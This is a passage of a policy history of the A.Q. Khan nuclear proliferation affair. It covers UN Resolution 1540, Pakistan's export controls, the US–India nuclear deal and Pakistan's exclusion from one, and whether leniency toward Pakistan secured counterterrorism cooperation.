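The affair helped produce two lasting rules. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons technology within its borders. Pakistan passed a stricter export control law that September. Neither measure penalised Pakistan for the sales Khan had already made, and Pakistan's diplomats worked to keep past conduct out of the resolution.

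The United States had started its main initiatives before Khan confessed. President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an arrangement for stopping suspicious cargo, in Poland on 31 May 2003. That September, he asked the UN General Assembly for a resolution against proliferation. Khan's exposure gave him a clear example of why both were needed.

### Bush's seven proposals

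In a speech at the National Defense University on 11 February 2004, six days after Musharraf pardoned Khan, Bush proposed seven measures, none of which mentioned Pakistan. He acknowledged that Khan had stayed on the Pakistani government's payroll for decades, but he also spoke of nuclear designs "stolen from the Pakistani Government", which presented Pakistan as a victim of the trade.

| Proposal | What followed |
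|---|---|
| 1. Extend the PSI from shipments to laboratories, middlemen and money | More than 100 governments endorsed the PSI, but it still dealt mainly with shipments |
| 2. A UN resolution requiring states to criminalise proliferation, control exports and secure materials | Resolution 1540, April 2004 |
| 3. Extend aid for securing weapons materials and employing weapons scientists beyond the former Soviet Union | In May 2004 the US Energy Department launched the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which helped research reactors stop using weapons-grade uranium |
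| 4. Guarantee reactor fuel to states that give up enrichment and reprocessing, and sell neither technology to states without working plants | The NSG did not adopt the ban; in 2011 it agreed on conditions for such sales |
| 5. From 2005, let only states that have signed the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement with the IAEA, import civilian nuclear equipment | The NSG did not adopt this as a general rule; its 2011 conditions ask for the protocol, or a regional equivalent, for enrichment and reprocessing sales |
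| 6. A special IAEA committee on safeguards and verification | The IAEA board created one in 2005; it lapsed in 2007 without agreeing on recommendations |
| 7. Bar states under investigation from the IAEA board | Not adopted |

The last four proposals dealt mostly with countries that buy nuclear technology or break their promises to inspectors. Bush had Iran in mind, since it had just finished a two-year term on the IAEA board while inspectors were investigating it. These measures would have had little effect on a seller like Khan, who operated without the NSG's permission. Iran said it had gone to the black market because other countries refused to sell it enrichment technology, so tighter restrictions could have brought Khan more customers.

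The Arms Control Association argued in 2004 that Bush's measures, "even taken together, are unlikely to prevent another Khan affair". It reasoned that export controls work by slowing the spread of technology while diplomats try to persuade a government that it does not need the bomb. A supplier who can provide drawings, parts, uranium gas and a weapon design removes most of that delay.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

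The Proliferation Security Initiative had 11 members at the time of Bush's speech, and Canada, Norway and Singapore were about to join. Members shared intelligence, tracked cargo, held joint exercises and said they were prepared to search ships and aircraft. The initiative was not based on a treaty and gave members no new legal powers, so each government acted under its existing laws.

Bush cited the BBC China as an example of what the members could do. It was a favourable case because the ship belonged to a German company and was searched in an Italian port, where two friendly governments had the authority they needed. Khan's trade with North Korea would have been much harder to stop. Some of the missile cargo apparently travelled on Pakistani government aircraft, which foreign officials cannot lawfully search without Pakistan's consent.

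### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace and allows the Council to bind all member states. A footnote in the resolution defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned.

Under this definition, a government employee can be a non-State actor. Khan was a public servant, but he would count as one if nobody with lawful authority had approved his sales. So would an officer who took a bribe to let a shipment through. The definition is harder to apply if an army chief approved a sale without telling the prime minister, because Pakistan's leaders later disagreed about who had been in charge of the nuclear programme.

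The first five paragraphs contain the binding decisions.

Paragraph 1 of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids states to support non-State actors who try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. It does not cover sales between governments, so Pakistan would not have broken it by selling centrifuges to Libya as state policy.

**Paragraph 2** requires states to pass and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-State actors to do, attempt, assist in or finance any of these things. It covers weapons and delivery systems. The next paragraph covers centrifuges as "related materials", which include equipment and technology that could help to make a weapon.

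Paragraph 3, the part that best fits the Khan network, requires domestic controls on weapons and related materials. States must account for and guard sensitive items, which Pakistan had failed to do with the used centrifuges that Khan sold to Iran. They must police brokers such as Tahir, who arranged deals between makers and buyers in different countries. They must also control exports, transit, re-exports, and the financing and transport of this trade, check who the final user is, and punish violations. Since 2004, Malaysia, where the factory stood, and the United Arab Emirates, through which the parts passed, have had to meet the same standard as Pakistan.

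Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all the Council's members, for no more than two years, to report on how states were carrying out the resolution. It "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months, weaker wording than the "shall" of the earlier paragraphs.

Under **paragraph 5**, none of the resolution's obligations change the rights of countries that belong to the existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

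The remaining paragraphs are mostly requests and encouragement. The Council asked states to draw up control lists (paragraph 6), help those that lack the means (7), and support the treaties they belong to and inform industry of its duties (8). It also asked them to promote dialogue (9) and cooperate against trafficking (10). In paragraph 11 it said that it would monitor progress closely and take "further decisions which may be required", and in paragraph 12 it kept the subject on its agenda.

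### What it leaves out

The resolution sets no penalty for a state that ignores it. Germany's ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, who presided over the vote, said any enforcement would need a further decision by the whole Council, and Britain had said the same six days earlier. In the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, an American official called a Chapter VII resolution "the toughest mandate" the UN could give. The resolution does bind every state, but each of the five permanent members can veto a further decision, and one of them, China, was Pakistan's closest supplier.

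The Council also did not define "appropriate" and "effective" or attach a list of goods to control. South Africa warned that states would end up with many different lists and that, without a common one, enforcers would not know exactly what to look for. Malaysia's nuclear experts had already struggled to identify the SCOPE parts. Germany regretted that the text had no explicit language on verification.

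South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, identified a more basic weakness. He said smugglers who apply for export licences use front companies, so officials can stop them only if somebody shares intelligence about the real buyer. Tahir had told SCOPE that the parts it was making were for the oil and gas industry, and a licensing officer told the same would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. American and British intelligence knew the story was false but did not approach Malaysia until November 2003, three months after the last of the factory's four shipments. The resolution encourages cooperation against trafficking but does not oblige any government to share its intelligence.

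### How Pakistan changed the text

Pakistan held an elected seat on the Council in 2004 and was the member most uneasy about the draft. American officials spent about three months writing it, three more persuading the other permanent members, and a final month on the rest of the Council. They wanted a vote before the end of April because Pakistan would take over the Council's presidency in May.

More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak at an open debate on 22 April, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, told them his country had recently "detected and dismantled" a proliferation network involving its own nationals. That description left out the seizure of the BBC China and the disclosures by Iran and Libya that had forced Pakistan to investigate.

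Akram raised several objections to the draft:

- The Council had no right to prescribe laws to member states. Five of its members kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action against themselves.
- A text about non-State actors placed all its duties on states, whose parliaments had not agreed to them.
- The danger was real but not imminent, so Chapter VII did not apply, and invoking it might later serve to justify sanctions or force.
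- The committee's role was vague, and some governments might use it to demand that countries explain why they had not joined the NPT.
- Pakistan could not accept control lists written by groups to which it did not belong.

He also argued that existing treaties required most of the necessary laws. This was a weak argument for Pakistan to make about nuclear technology, since it had stayed out of the NPT.

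The complaint about legislation had wider support. The Council was imposing general and permanent duties on all 191 members at once, while a treaty binds only the states that join it. India feared that this would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Algeria accepted the resolution only as an exception, saying that the Council had no power under the Charter to legislate for the world. France replied that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to write its own laws, but Spain, another sponsor, said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". The sponsors' best argument was speed, and Singapore, which agreed that a treaty would be ideal, said that negotiating one could take years. Many governments also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament, and they got a mention of it in the preamble.

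The sponsors revised the draft three times. China had the word "interdiction" removed because it distrusted the PSI, and paragraph 10 now refers to "cooperative action" against trafficking. Pakistan obtained wording that limits the passages on treaties to states that have joined those treaties. It also had the sponsors group the binding paragraphs together to make clear that the others were not obligations.

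Pakistan's most useful gain was the word "henceforth" in the preamble. Its delegate, Akram, said after the vote that the word made clear the resolution was "not retroactive" (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). The Arms Control Association thought Pakistan wanted to protect itself from further pressure over Khan. Washington did not resist, and the US delegate had told the open debate that the text would set a standard for the future "rather than judging past actions".

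The word protected Pakistan less than Akram implied. The duty to secure sensitive technology has applied since the vote, and it arguably covers any centrifuge drawings or bomb designs that Khan's former associates in Pakistan still held. But it gave no foreign government the right to inspect them. Akram said Pakistan would not accept "any demand for access, much less inspections", or share information that would harm its national security.

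All 15 members of the Council, including Pakistan, voted for the resolution. Akram assured them that anyone who broke Pakistan's laws on such technology could face legal action, including prosecution, though Musharraf had pardoned Khan less than three months earlier.

### Pakistan's export control law

Akram also claimed that Pakistan already met most of the resolution's requirements and was strengthening its export laws. Pakistan's parliament passed the new law in September 2004. It covers goods and technology related to nuclear and biological weapons and the missiles that could carry them, including goods in transit and technology shared without a physical shipment. It applies to Pakistanis abroad as well as at home, which matters because Khan did much of his business in Dubai. Offenders face up to 14 years in prison, a fine of up to five million rupees and the loss of their assets. Khan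 made his sales before the law existed, and he kept his assets. In 2007 Pakistan set up an office in its foreign ministry to issue export licences.

It is hard to say how much of this the resolution caused. American officials had begun serious talks with Pakistan about export controls in 2003, and Khan's exposure gave its government reason enough to act. The resolution did let Pakistan's leaders present the law at home as a duty to the UN instead of a concession to Washington.

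American money contributed little to the new rules. The Arms Control Association noted that the administration asked Congress for $1 million to help Pakistan with export controls in fiscal year 2005, out of $700 million in proposed aid. The association wanted Washington to spend more and to focus on ending the exemption for defence agencies. Ending the exemption was the right priority because Khan had run a state weapons laboratory.

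### Twenty years of reports

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the committee a first report, and 157 had named an official contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). These figures show wide acceptance of a resolution that many governments had resented, but they are weaker evidence of effective controls, because a state can report a law that its customs officers never enforce.

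In South-East Asia, where the network had its factory, six of ASEAN's 11 members had export control laws by 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Malaysia passed its law in 2010, six years after its police reported on SCOPE. The newsletter also reports that officials at a meeting in Manila in March 2026 repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a country's controls.

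The resolution first allowed the committee two years, but the Council has renewed it several times, most recently in 2022, when it extended the committee's mandate by ten years, to 30 November 2032 (Security Council Report, *S/RES/2663*). The committee completed a comprehensive review that year and must finish the next by December 2027. In 2025 its chair still described full implementation as "a long-term task" (1540 Committee, 2025).

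The committee works by consensus, so any one member can hold it up. In March 2026 it had no chair, because Council members were still negotiating who would lead the Council's committees, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled. The United States wanted the experts to work with less supervision, while Russia wanted them under the committee's strict direction. Washington complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. The committee published its first technical guide to export controls only recently, more than 20 years after the Council first required states to have them.

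### Did the new rules let Pakistan off?

Critics objected that the resolution treated proliferation as a crime by private smugglers and overlooked the role of governments. South Africa said that the draft ignored "the threat to international peace and security posed by proliferation by States". India's ambassador, Vijay Nambiar, said that states could not escape accountability "on grounds that proliferation was the result of private enterprise". He did not name Pakistan, but Pakistan had explained Khan's activities that way. Nambiar also warned against rewarding states that had spread such technology. Five weeks earlier, Powell had announced that Pakistan would become a major non-NATO ally. As Pakistan's rival, India had its own reasons to embarrass it, but its description of American policy was accurate.

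New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, gave the best reply when he said that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 filled a major gap by placing restraints on states that had "deliberately chosen to stand outside" the main treaties. Pakistan had broken no treaty when Khan sold centrifuges to Libya, because it had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. From April 2004, the resolution legally required Pakistan to control its exports, guard its nuclear materials and punish smugglers.

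The resolution does place some responsibility on governments, so the critics were also only partly right that it overlooks them. Paragraph 3 creates something close to a duty of due diligence, meaning that a state must take reasonable steps to stop people under its control from doing harm. A government can violate this duty through carelessness, even if no official approved a sale. The American sanctions laws were much harder to apply, because the president first had to find that Pakistan as a country had delivered the goods. If a second scientist sold centrifuges from a Pakistani laboratory today, other governments could accuse Pakistan of failing in its duty without proving that any general knew.

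The critics were right about punishment, since no state has faced Security Council sanctions for failing to carry out the resolution. The committee's main tools are reports, advice and training. A careless government that is a useful ally therefore has little to fear from the resolution unless a powerful state is willing to press the case against it.

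## Why was Pakistan refused a nuclear deal like India's?

On 2 March 2006, in New Delhi, President Bush settled the terms of civilian nuclear trade with India. Two days later, in Islamabad, he indicated that Pakistan should not expect the same. American officials justified the Indian deal mainly by India's size, democracy and growing power, and they seldom mentioned Khan. But Khan's record was an easy reason to cite when Pakistan asked for equal treatment, and members of Congress were still citing it almost ten years later.

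### What India obtained

Under US law and NSG rules, a state that the NPT did not recognise as a nuclear power could generally buy reactors and fuel only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India would not accept them on its bomb plants, so it did not qualify. In *Testimony*, Milhollin (2006) reminded the Senate that Congress had adopted these export laws in response to India.

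In July 2005 Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to seek an exception. Congress changed the law in December 2006, the NSG exempted India in September 2008, and the two countries signed a cooperation agreement that October. India could now import reactors and uranium without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. Carter (2006) wrote in *Assessing the India Deal* that Bush had fulfilled India's thirty-year quest for recognition as a sixth "legitimate" nuclear power.

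In return, India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under permanent safeguards. The plan covered nearly two-thirds of its current and planned thermal power reactors, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006). India left out its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium for weapons, and accepted no limit on its arsenal.

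### "Different needs and different histories"

At a news conference in Islamabad on 4 March 2006, a reporter asked Bush whether he was working on a civilian nuclear deal for Pakistan. Bush said Musharraf had raised the matter, and he had told Musharraf that Pakistan and India were "different countries with different needs and different histories", according to the White House's *President Bush and President Musharraf of Pakistan Discuss Strengthened Relationship* (2006). AP's *Bush, Musharraf renew anti-terror alliance* (2006) reported that Bush's staff said this was a diplomatic way of saying no, at least for the time being.

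The word "histories" was the closest Bush came to mentioning Khan. Earlier in the same news conference he had called Pakistan "an important partner in fighting proliferation". Rice was more direct a month later, telling Congress that India, unlike Pakistan, had an admirable record on nonproliferation (RFE/RL's *U.S.: Rice Urges Congress To Approve India Nuclear Deal* (2006)). Pakistan's foreign minister, Khursheed Kasuri, raised the question again that week with Richard Boucher, by then the State Department's senior official for South Asia. According to VOA Bangla, Boucher said that Washington did not duplicate things for India and Pakistan.

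### How much did Khan count?

Nicholas Burns, who had negotiated the deal, gave the fullest early statement of the administration's reasons in his November 2005 testimony, printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2005). He described India as a democracy that would soon have the world's largest population and probably one of its five largest economies. He also cited its "lucrative and growing energy market" and its "solid record" of keeping nuclear technology from spreading. He said the United States did not plan to offer such cooperation to any other country, but his testimony did not mention Pakistan or Khan.

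Rice also left Khan out of her opening remarks to the Senate, *The U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2006). She forecast that the deal would create 3,000 to 5,000 direct American jobs and 10,000 to 15,000 indirect ones. That was optimistic, since no American company had started building a reactor in India by 2025.

Neither Burns nor Rice presented the deal as a counterweight to China. They came closest when Burns spoke of the world's political and economic focus shifting towards Asia and Rice called India a potential "pillar of stability in a rapidly changing Asia". Tom Lantos told the House more bluntly that there was a chance of a "historic geostrategic realignment" (the House Committee on International Relations' *The U.S.–India Global Partnership* (2006)). China was probably a larger motive than officials admitted, but their public statements support that only indirectly.

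The administration therefore cited India's export record to show that the deal was safe, but it wanted the deal for reasons of strategy and trade. Pakistan had much less to offer strategically or commercially. Its economy was a fraction of the size of India's, and China was its closest nuclear supplier. The administration would have had little reason to make an exception for Pakistan even if Khan had never sold nuclear technology.

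According to Rice's written answers, the administration considered a law based on general criteria but, after consulting Congress, preferred one that applied only to India. Under general criteria, Pakistan could have tried to qualify, and Congress would have had to decide whether a past leak disqualified it. That decision would have shown how much Khan's record counted. The table compares India's main promises with Pakistan's position ten years later.

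| India's promise in 2005 | Pakistan's position by 2015 |
|---|---|
| Put civilian facilities under safeguards | Its three power reactors were under safeguards, and it promised the same for future ones |
| Follow the export rules of the NSG and the missile control group | Its control lists included their items, but American officials found gaps in the 2011 version |
| Hold no more nuclear tests | It had held none since 1998 |
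| Work towards a treaty ending production of bomb material | It was blocking negotiations on one |
| Sign the Additional Protocol on inspections | It had not signed |

Pakistan fell short on inspections and the treaty. Its position on exports, where Khan had done the damage, had become fairly close to what the United States had asked of India.

### Can a state that leaked technology be trusted with more?

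The usual argument for refusal is that Pakistan let its most sensitive technology leak and so should not receive more. Ted Poe, a Texas Republican, made a version of this argument when he opened a hearing in December 2015 (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Civil Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan*, 2015). He listed Khan's customers and said that Pakistan should start by disclosing exactly whom it had supplied.

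Pakistan usually replies that Khan acted privately. This distinction mattered under American sanctions law, but it matters less to a supplier deciding whether to trust Pakistan with nuclear technology. Even if no general approved any sale, the government guarded its technology poorly by letting the head of its laboratory sell it for years.

A better reply is that Pakistan has reformed. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, told the House hearing that Pakistan's work with the United States to secure its arsenal had been largely positive. But export controls, the best-known reform, do not fully answer the concern. Kerr and Nikitin point out that Khan acted as a government official, so his sales do not necessarily show that export controls had failed. Reforms inside the laboratories, such as stricter security clearances, are more relevant. Pakistani officials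 acknowledged in 2007 that they had more to do to control nuclear expertise.

Besides Khan, two retired scientists from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, caused alarm by meeting Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in August 2001 and discussing bomb design. Pakistan questioned them and put them under house arrest in 2002 but never charged them. It is unclear how much they helped bin Laden. The commission runs Pakistan's civilian reactors, so it would have been the main recipient of American cooperation, in which Khan's laboratory would have had little part.

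The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that civilian cooperation would give Pakistan much more to leak. A deal like India's would have supplied Pakistan with power reactors and fuel subject to IAEA inspection, which would be of little use to a smuggler whose customers want centrifuges. The United States told its NSG partners that it did not intend to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology, and it could have set the same limit for Pakistan.

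Fuel is a more serious problem. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, told the House that imported uranium had let India devote more of its own scarce uranium to weapons. He thought Pakistan's military would benefit just as much. This is a good reason to refuse Pakistan, but it applied equally to India and does not depend on anything Khan did.

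India's record on proliferation was also flawed. The plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, came from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, although India had promised to use the material peacefully. Richard Lugar told the Senate that this had violated India's pledges to Washington, and that the United States had recently sanctioned Indian scientists for giving nuclear information to Iran. In December 2005, five months after Bush and Singh announced the deal, Washington also penalised two Indian chemical companies for sales to Iran.

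India's record was imperfect, as critics said, but it was not equivalent to Pakistan's. India's government misused civilian nuclear help to build its own bomb, while the head of Pakistan's enrichment laboratory supplied nuclear technology to three other countries. Officials who mainly feared the spread of weapons to new states had good reason to prefer India, but those who mainly feared that civilian help would be diverted to a weapons programme had more reason to worry about India, because it had already done this.

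### Pakistan keeps asking

In 2010, during a new round of strategic dialogue with the Obama administration, Pakistan sent American officials a 56-page document that included a request for support for its civilian nuclear programme. The US ambassador, Anne Patterson, said the two governments were "beginning to have a discussion" about it. In July Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, indicated that the United States did not support changing the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for Pakistan as it had for India. An assistant secretary, Robert Blake, repeated this position on 18 March 2011, according to Kerr and Nikitin.

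Clinton signed the certification that released Pakistan's weapons grants on the same day. The administration thus judged Pakistan's cooperation good enough for military aid while it still opposed opening nuclear trade. Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani tried again that June, telling visiting members of Congress that nuclear cooperation would help build "a positive image of the US in the country".

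In October 2015 news reports claimed that the administration was exploring a deal after all, but officials denied that formal negotiations were under way. Husain Haqqani, a former Pakistani ambassador to Washington, told the House that the idea was for Pakistan to limit its weapons and missiles to what it needed against India, and that the United States might then support an NSG waiver. The terms he described did not require any further disclosure about Khan.

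Earlier that year Toby Dalton and Michael Krepon, two American specialists on South Asia, had proposed a related approach in *A Normal Nuclear Pakistan*. They wanted Pakistan to earn a place in the nuclear mainstream by taking steps of its own, such as limiting short-range nuclear weapons and lifting its block on the treaty to end production of bomb material. But Pakistan wanted the same treatment as India, which had accepted no limits on its arsenal. Perkovich told the House that this left no terms both Washington and Islamabad would accept.

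Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, saw no chance that Congress would approve a deal, but he argued that the aim should be to improve Pakistan's future behaviour, "not to punish Pakistan for the proliferation of the past". His remark suggests that some members saw refusal as a punishment.

### The NSG applications and China's reactors

Perkovich also suggested that the NSG should set the same entry conditions for India, Israel and Pakistan. Otherwise India could join alone and, because the group decides by consensus, block Pakistan permanently. Haqqani told the same hearing that Pakistani officials saw no advantage in membership, since China already supplied Pakistan.

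India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, Pakistan about a week after India. The United States backed India, but China objected to admitting a state that had not signed the NPT, and the members could not agree at their meeting in Seoul that June. Neither country had joined by 2025. Exclusion hurt India less, because its 2008 exemption from the group's rules already allowed it to import reactors and fuel. In January 2025 the United States also removed three Indian nuclear organisations from its list of restricted buyers.

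Pakistan relied on China for reactors. In April 2006 Rice told the Senate that she knew of no Chinese plans to sell Pakistan more reactors, and that any such sale would need the NSG's agreement, which the United States would not support. In 2008, the year India received its exemption, China agreed to build two more at Chashma, in Punjab province. The Obama administration later told Congress that the agreement was a response to the American deal with India. China argued that commitments made before it joined the NSG in 2004 covered the sale. Washington disagreed but did not stop the sale.

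China also built two larger reactors at Karachi. By 2022 all four were running, and construction of another at Chashma began in December 2024. Pakistan was therefore able to expand its nuclear power despite the NSG's refusal, but the refusal left it dependent on one supplier, with less choice over price and design.

### Was the refusal a penalty?

Washington never announced the refusal as a penalty for Khan's sales, but in effect it was the only lasting penalty on the Pakistani state. The others had expired or were imposed on individuals and firms. After Khan died in 2021, Pakistan was still excluded from the nuclear trade open to India.

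Pakistan lost the chance to be treated like India, which Haqqani thought was its main reason for wanting a deal. The refusal took away nothing Pakistan already had, because the ordinary rules already barred it from most nuclear trade.

Israel, which is also outside the NPT, did not receive an exemption either, although it is a much closer American ally than Pakistan and has had no scandal like Khan's. This suggests that India received one because of its strategic and commercial value, and that Pakistan might have been refused even without the Khan scandal. The comparison is imperfect, because Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and a formal deal would have raised awkward questions about them.

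Internal American records from 2005 and 2006 could settle how much Khan mattered. The case for calling the refusal a penalty would be much stronger if they showed that officials had considered including Pakistan and rejected it because of him, or had offered to reconsider in return for access to him. If officials never seriously considered any country but India, the case would be weaker. The 2015 reports already weaken that case, because the condition they mentioned was a smaller arsenal, with no new account of what Khan had sold.

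## Was sparing Pakistan worth the counterterrorism help?

Pakistan helped the United States catch senior al-Qaeda members and supply its troops in Afghanistan. Much of that help came before Khan confessed in February 2004, so it did not result from Washington's leniency afterwards. Leniency could at most have protected the later help, some of which Pakistan had its own reasons to provide. The administration's decision in March 2005 to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters without obtaining access to Khan is the hardest to defend.

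### What each side gave

Soon after the September 2001 attacks, Musharraf broke with the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan, and opened Pakistan's bases and airspace to American forces. Supplies for the war travelled from the port of Karachi to the border at Torkham and on to the American base at Bagram, according to Christine Fair, a political scientist at Georgetown University. The route stayed reliable until 2008, when attacks on the convoys increased.

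Pakistani officers, often working with the CIA, also arrested several of al-Qaeda's best-known members. They caught Abu Zubaydah in Faisalabad in March 2002, Ramzi bin al-Shibh in Karachi that September, and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 2001 attacks, in Rawalpindi in March 2003. Bush said in June 2003 that Pakistan had captured more than 500 al-Qaeda and Taliban members (*President Bush Welcomes President Musharraf to Camp David*, 2003). Musharraf wrote in his 2006 memoir that Pakistan had captured a little under 700 al-Qaeda members and handed 369 of them to the United States. The two counts may not cover the same groups, but they suggest that most of the arrests had been made by June 2003.

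| When | What Pakistan did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to May 2003 | Opened bases, airspace and the supply route; made most of its best-known arrests | Waived the nuclear sanctions; gave over $1.5 billion in aid; cancelled $1 billion of debt |
| June 2003 | Said its army had entered the tribal areas on the Afghan border | Promised $3 billion over five years, without F-16s |
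| **February 2004** | **Pardoned Khan** | **Did not object** |
| March to June 2004 | Fought a 12-day battle in the tribal areas, then sought a truce | Waived the ban on aid after a coup; made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally |
| July 2004 | Arrested Ahmed Khalfan Ghailani, wanted for the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa | |
| November 2004 | | Proposed selling patrol aircraft and 2,000 anti-tank missiles |
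| March to May 2005 | Arrested Abu Faraj al-Libbi, a senior al-Qaeda planner | Agreed to sell F-16s |

The main aid programme also predates the scandal. Pakistan received over $1.5 billion for fiscal years 2002 and 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The White House's *Visit of President Musharraf to Camp David* (2003) set out the $3 billion package that was to follow, in yearly instalments of $600 million. Counting money requested but not yet approved, the Congressional Research Service (2005) put direct aid for fiscal years 2002 to 2006 at about $3.4 billion, almost half of it for security.

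Washington paid for Pakistan's military help separately. In the spring of 2004 it was reimbursing Pakistan for logistics at more than $70 million a month, according to another report by the Congressional Research Service (2004). At that rate the payments came to about $840 million a year, more than the yearly aid instalment. According to Pentagon documents, the reimbursements totalled $1.32 billion between January 2003 and September 2004, roughly a third of what Pakistan spent on defence over the period.

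Bush granted Pakistan several new favours after the pardon. Three weeks later, in the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2004-25* (2004), he formally found that Pakistan was cooperating in the war on terrorism. The White House's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State* (2004) waived the ban on aid to governments that had taken power in a coup. On 16 June, he made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally in the White House's *Designation of the Islamic Republic of Pakistan as a Major Non-NATO Ally* (2004). A State Department spokesman had earlier said this status recognised "close and continuing cooperation" against terrorism, according to Outlook India's *Not A Zero Sum Game* (2004). The status committed Washington to little, since it carried no promise to defend Pakistan.

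The F-16s were worth much more to Pakistan. *Pakistan, India Get Green Light to Buy U.S. Fighter Jets* (Boese, 2005) reported that the decision of 25 March 2005 to let Pakistan buy them reversed 15 years of American policy. An official said there was "no set limit" on how many it could buy. This was a better offer than Pakistan had before Khan's exposure, when Bush said at Camp David in June 2003 that the new package would not include F-16s.

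Counterterrorism was only one of the motives for the F-16 sale. The administration argued that relations between India and Pakistan had improved since they nearly went to war in 2002, and it offered India the chance to buy American fighters too. Lockheed Martin was due to finish its last F-16 in 2008 and wanted the order to keep its factory open. After the administration formally announced the sale in June 2006, much of the commentary was about the benefits to American industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combat Aircraft Sales to South Asia*. By then Pakistan was to get 36 aircraft for about $3 billion, and congressional researchers questioned whether the planes would help it fight terrorists, as Aviation Week's *Congressional Research Service raises questions about F-16 sales to Pakistan* reported.

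### Did leniency buy any of the help?

Leniency towards Pakistan could have helped secure the arrests of 2002 and 2003 only if Washington was already being lenient over Khan at the time, and to some extent it was. Bush's advisers had left Khan off their list of demands in September 2001. In October 2002, after American officials leaked that Pakistani enrichment technology had reached North Korea, Colin Powell said that Musharraf had given him assurances and that "the past is the past". When a reporter asked whether countries that had helped North Korea's enrichment programme might lose American aid, the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, answered that "September 11th changed the world", according to the Arms Control Association.

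But Washington had not dropped the subject. Powell also warned that any further contact between Pakistan and North Korea "would have consequences". In March 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported growing concern that weapons proliferation could damage the partnership. That June, Dawn relayed a Washington Post report that the $3 billion package would depend on a yearly review of three subjects, including nuclear nonproliferation. Musharraf stood beside Bush when the package was announced and went on cooperating against al-Qaeda, which suggests that he could tolerate a nuclear condition, at least while it remained general and did not name Khan.

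The help that came after February 2004 was mixed. The 12-day battle in March was a serious operation, but in April Pakistan turned to "reconciliation" with the militants and the foreign fighters they were accused of sheltering. The top American commander in Afghanistan doubted that this would work. One of the militant leaders, Nek Muhammad, died in June in the first known American drone strike in Pakistan. Mark Mazzetti reported in The New York Times in 2013 that the CIA had killed Nek Muhammad, who was then mainly Pakistan's enemy, in exchange for the use of Pakistani airspace, and that Pakistan kept the drones away from its nuclear facilities. There is no sign that the deal he described involved Khan.

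Pakistan also had its own reasons to pursue al-Qaeda. Militants had tried to kill Musharraf twice in December 2003, and he had said at Camp David that Pakistan was moving against terrorism "in its own national interest". He would probably have continued to arrest al-Qaeda members even if Washington had pressed him about Khan. Pakistan had less reason to act against the Taliban, because its intelligence service had long supported them and wanted a friendly force in Afghanistan. Leniency was therefore most necessary for getting help against the Taliban, but Pakistan gave the least help there.

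### The four options

In its May 2005 report, the Congressional Research Service set out four policies that Washington could have adopted:

1. Accept Pakistan's nuclear conduct and its silence on Khan, in return for as much help as possible against terrorism.
2. Work through other countries and international rules to close supply networks, without penalising Pakistan or demanding a full account from it.
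3. Withhold the most valuable weapons until Pakistan cooperated on Khan.
4. Reimpose sanctions.

The researchers thought that the first option came closest to the administration's actual policy. The argument for it was that Musharraf would take more risks against terrorists if he trusted American support to last. They saw few benefits for nonproliferation and possibly high risks. Musharraf was still not cooperating fully against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and acting against every militant group might provoke a fatal backlash. There was evidence that junior air force personnel had colluded in attempts on his life. American support could not remove these dangers.

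The second option was compatible with the first, and the administration pursued both. It expanded its arrangement for intercepting cargo and obtained Resolution 1540. These measures made it harder for a new network to operate but did little to reveal what Khan's network had sold. The researchers pointed out that access to Khan would make it easier to close the black market. They also considered extending the programme that helped former Soviet states secure their weapons materials to Pakistan. There were legal obstacles because Pakistan was outside the NPT, and it was very unlikely to agree.

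Under the third option, Pakistan would have had to meet five demands before it received equipment such as F-16s:

- full cooperation on Khan's network;
- full cooperation on the ring that had bought detonator switches for Pakistan through Asher Karni;
- strict observance of American export laws;
- an absolute commitment not to transfer nuclear or missile technology again;
- no new nuclear tests, and restraint in its arms competition with India.

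In return, Washington could have offered a longer-lasting waiver of its nuclear and missile sanctions. The justification was that the F-16s would create problems for the United States beyond their price. India would try to match them, and one study described the F-16 as possibly Pakistan's main nuclear-capable aircraft, able to carry a one-tonne bomb 1,400 kilometres.

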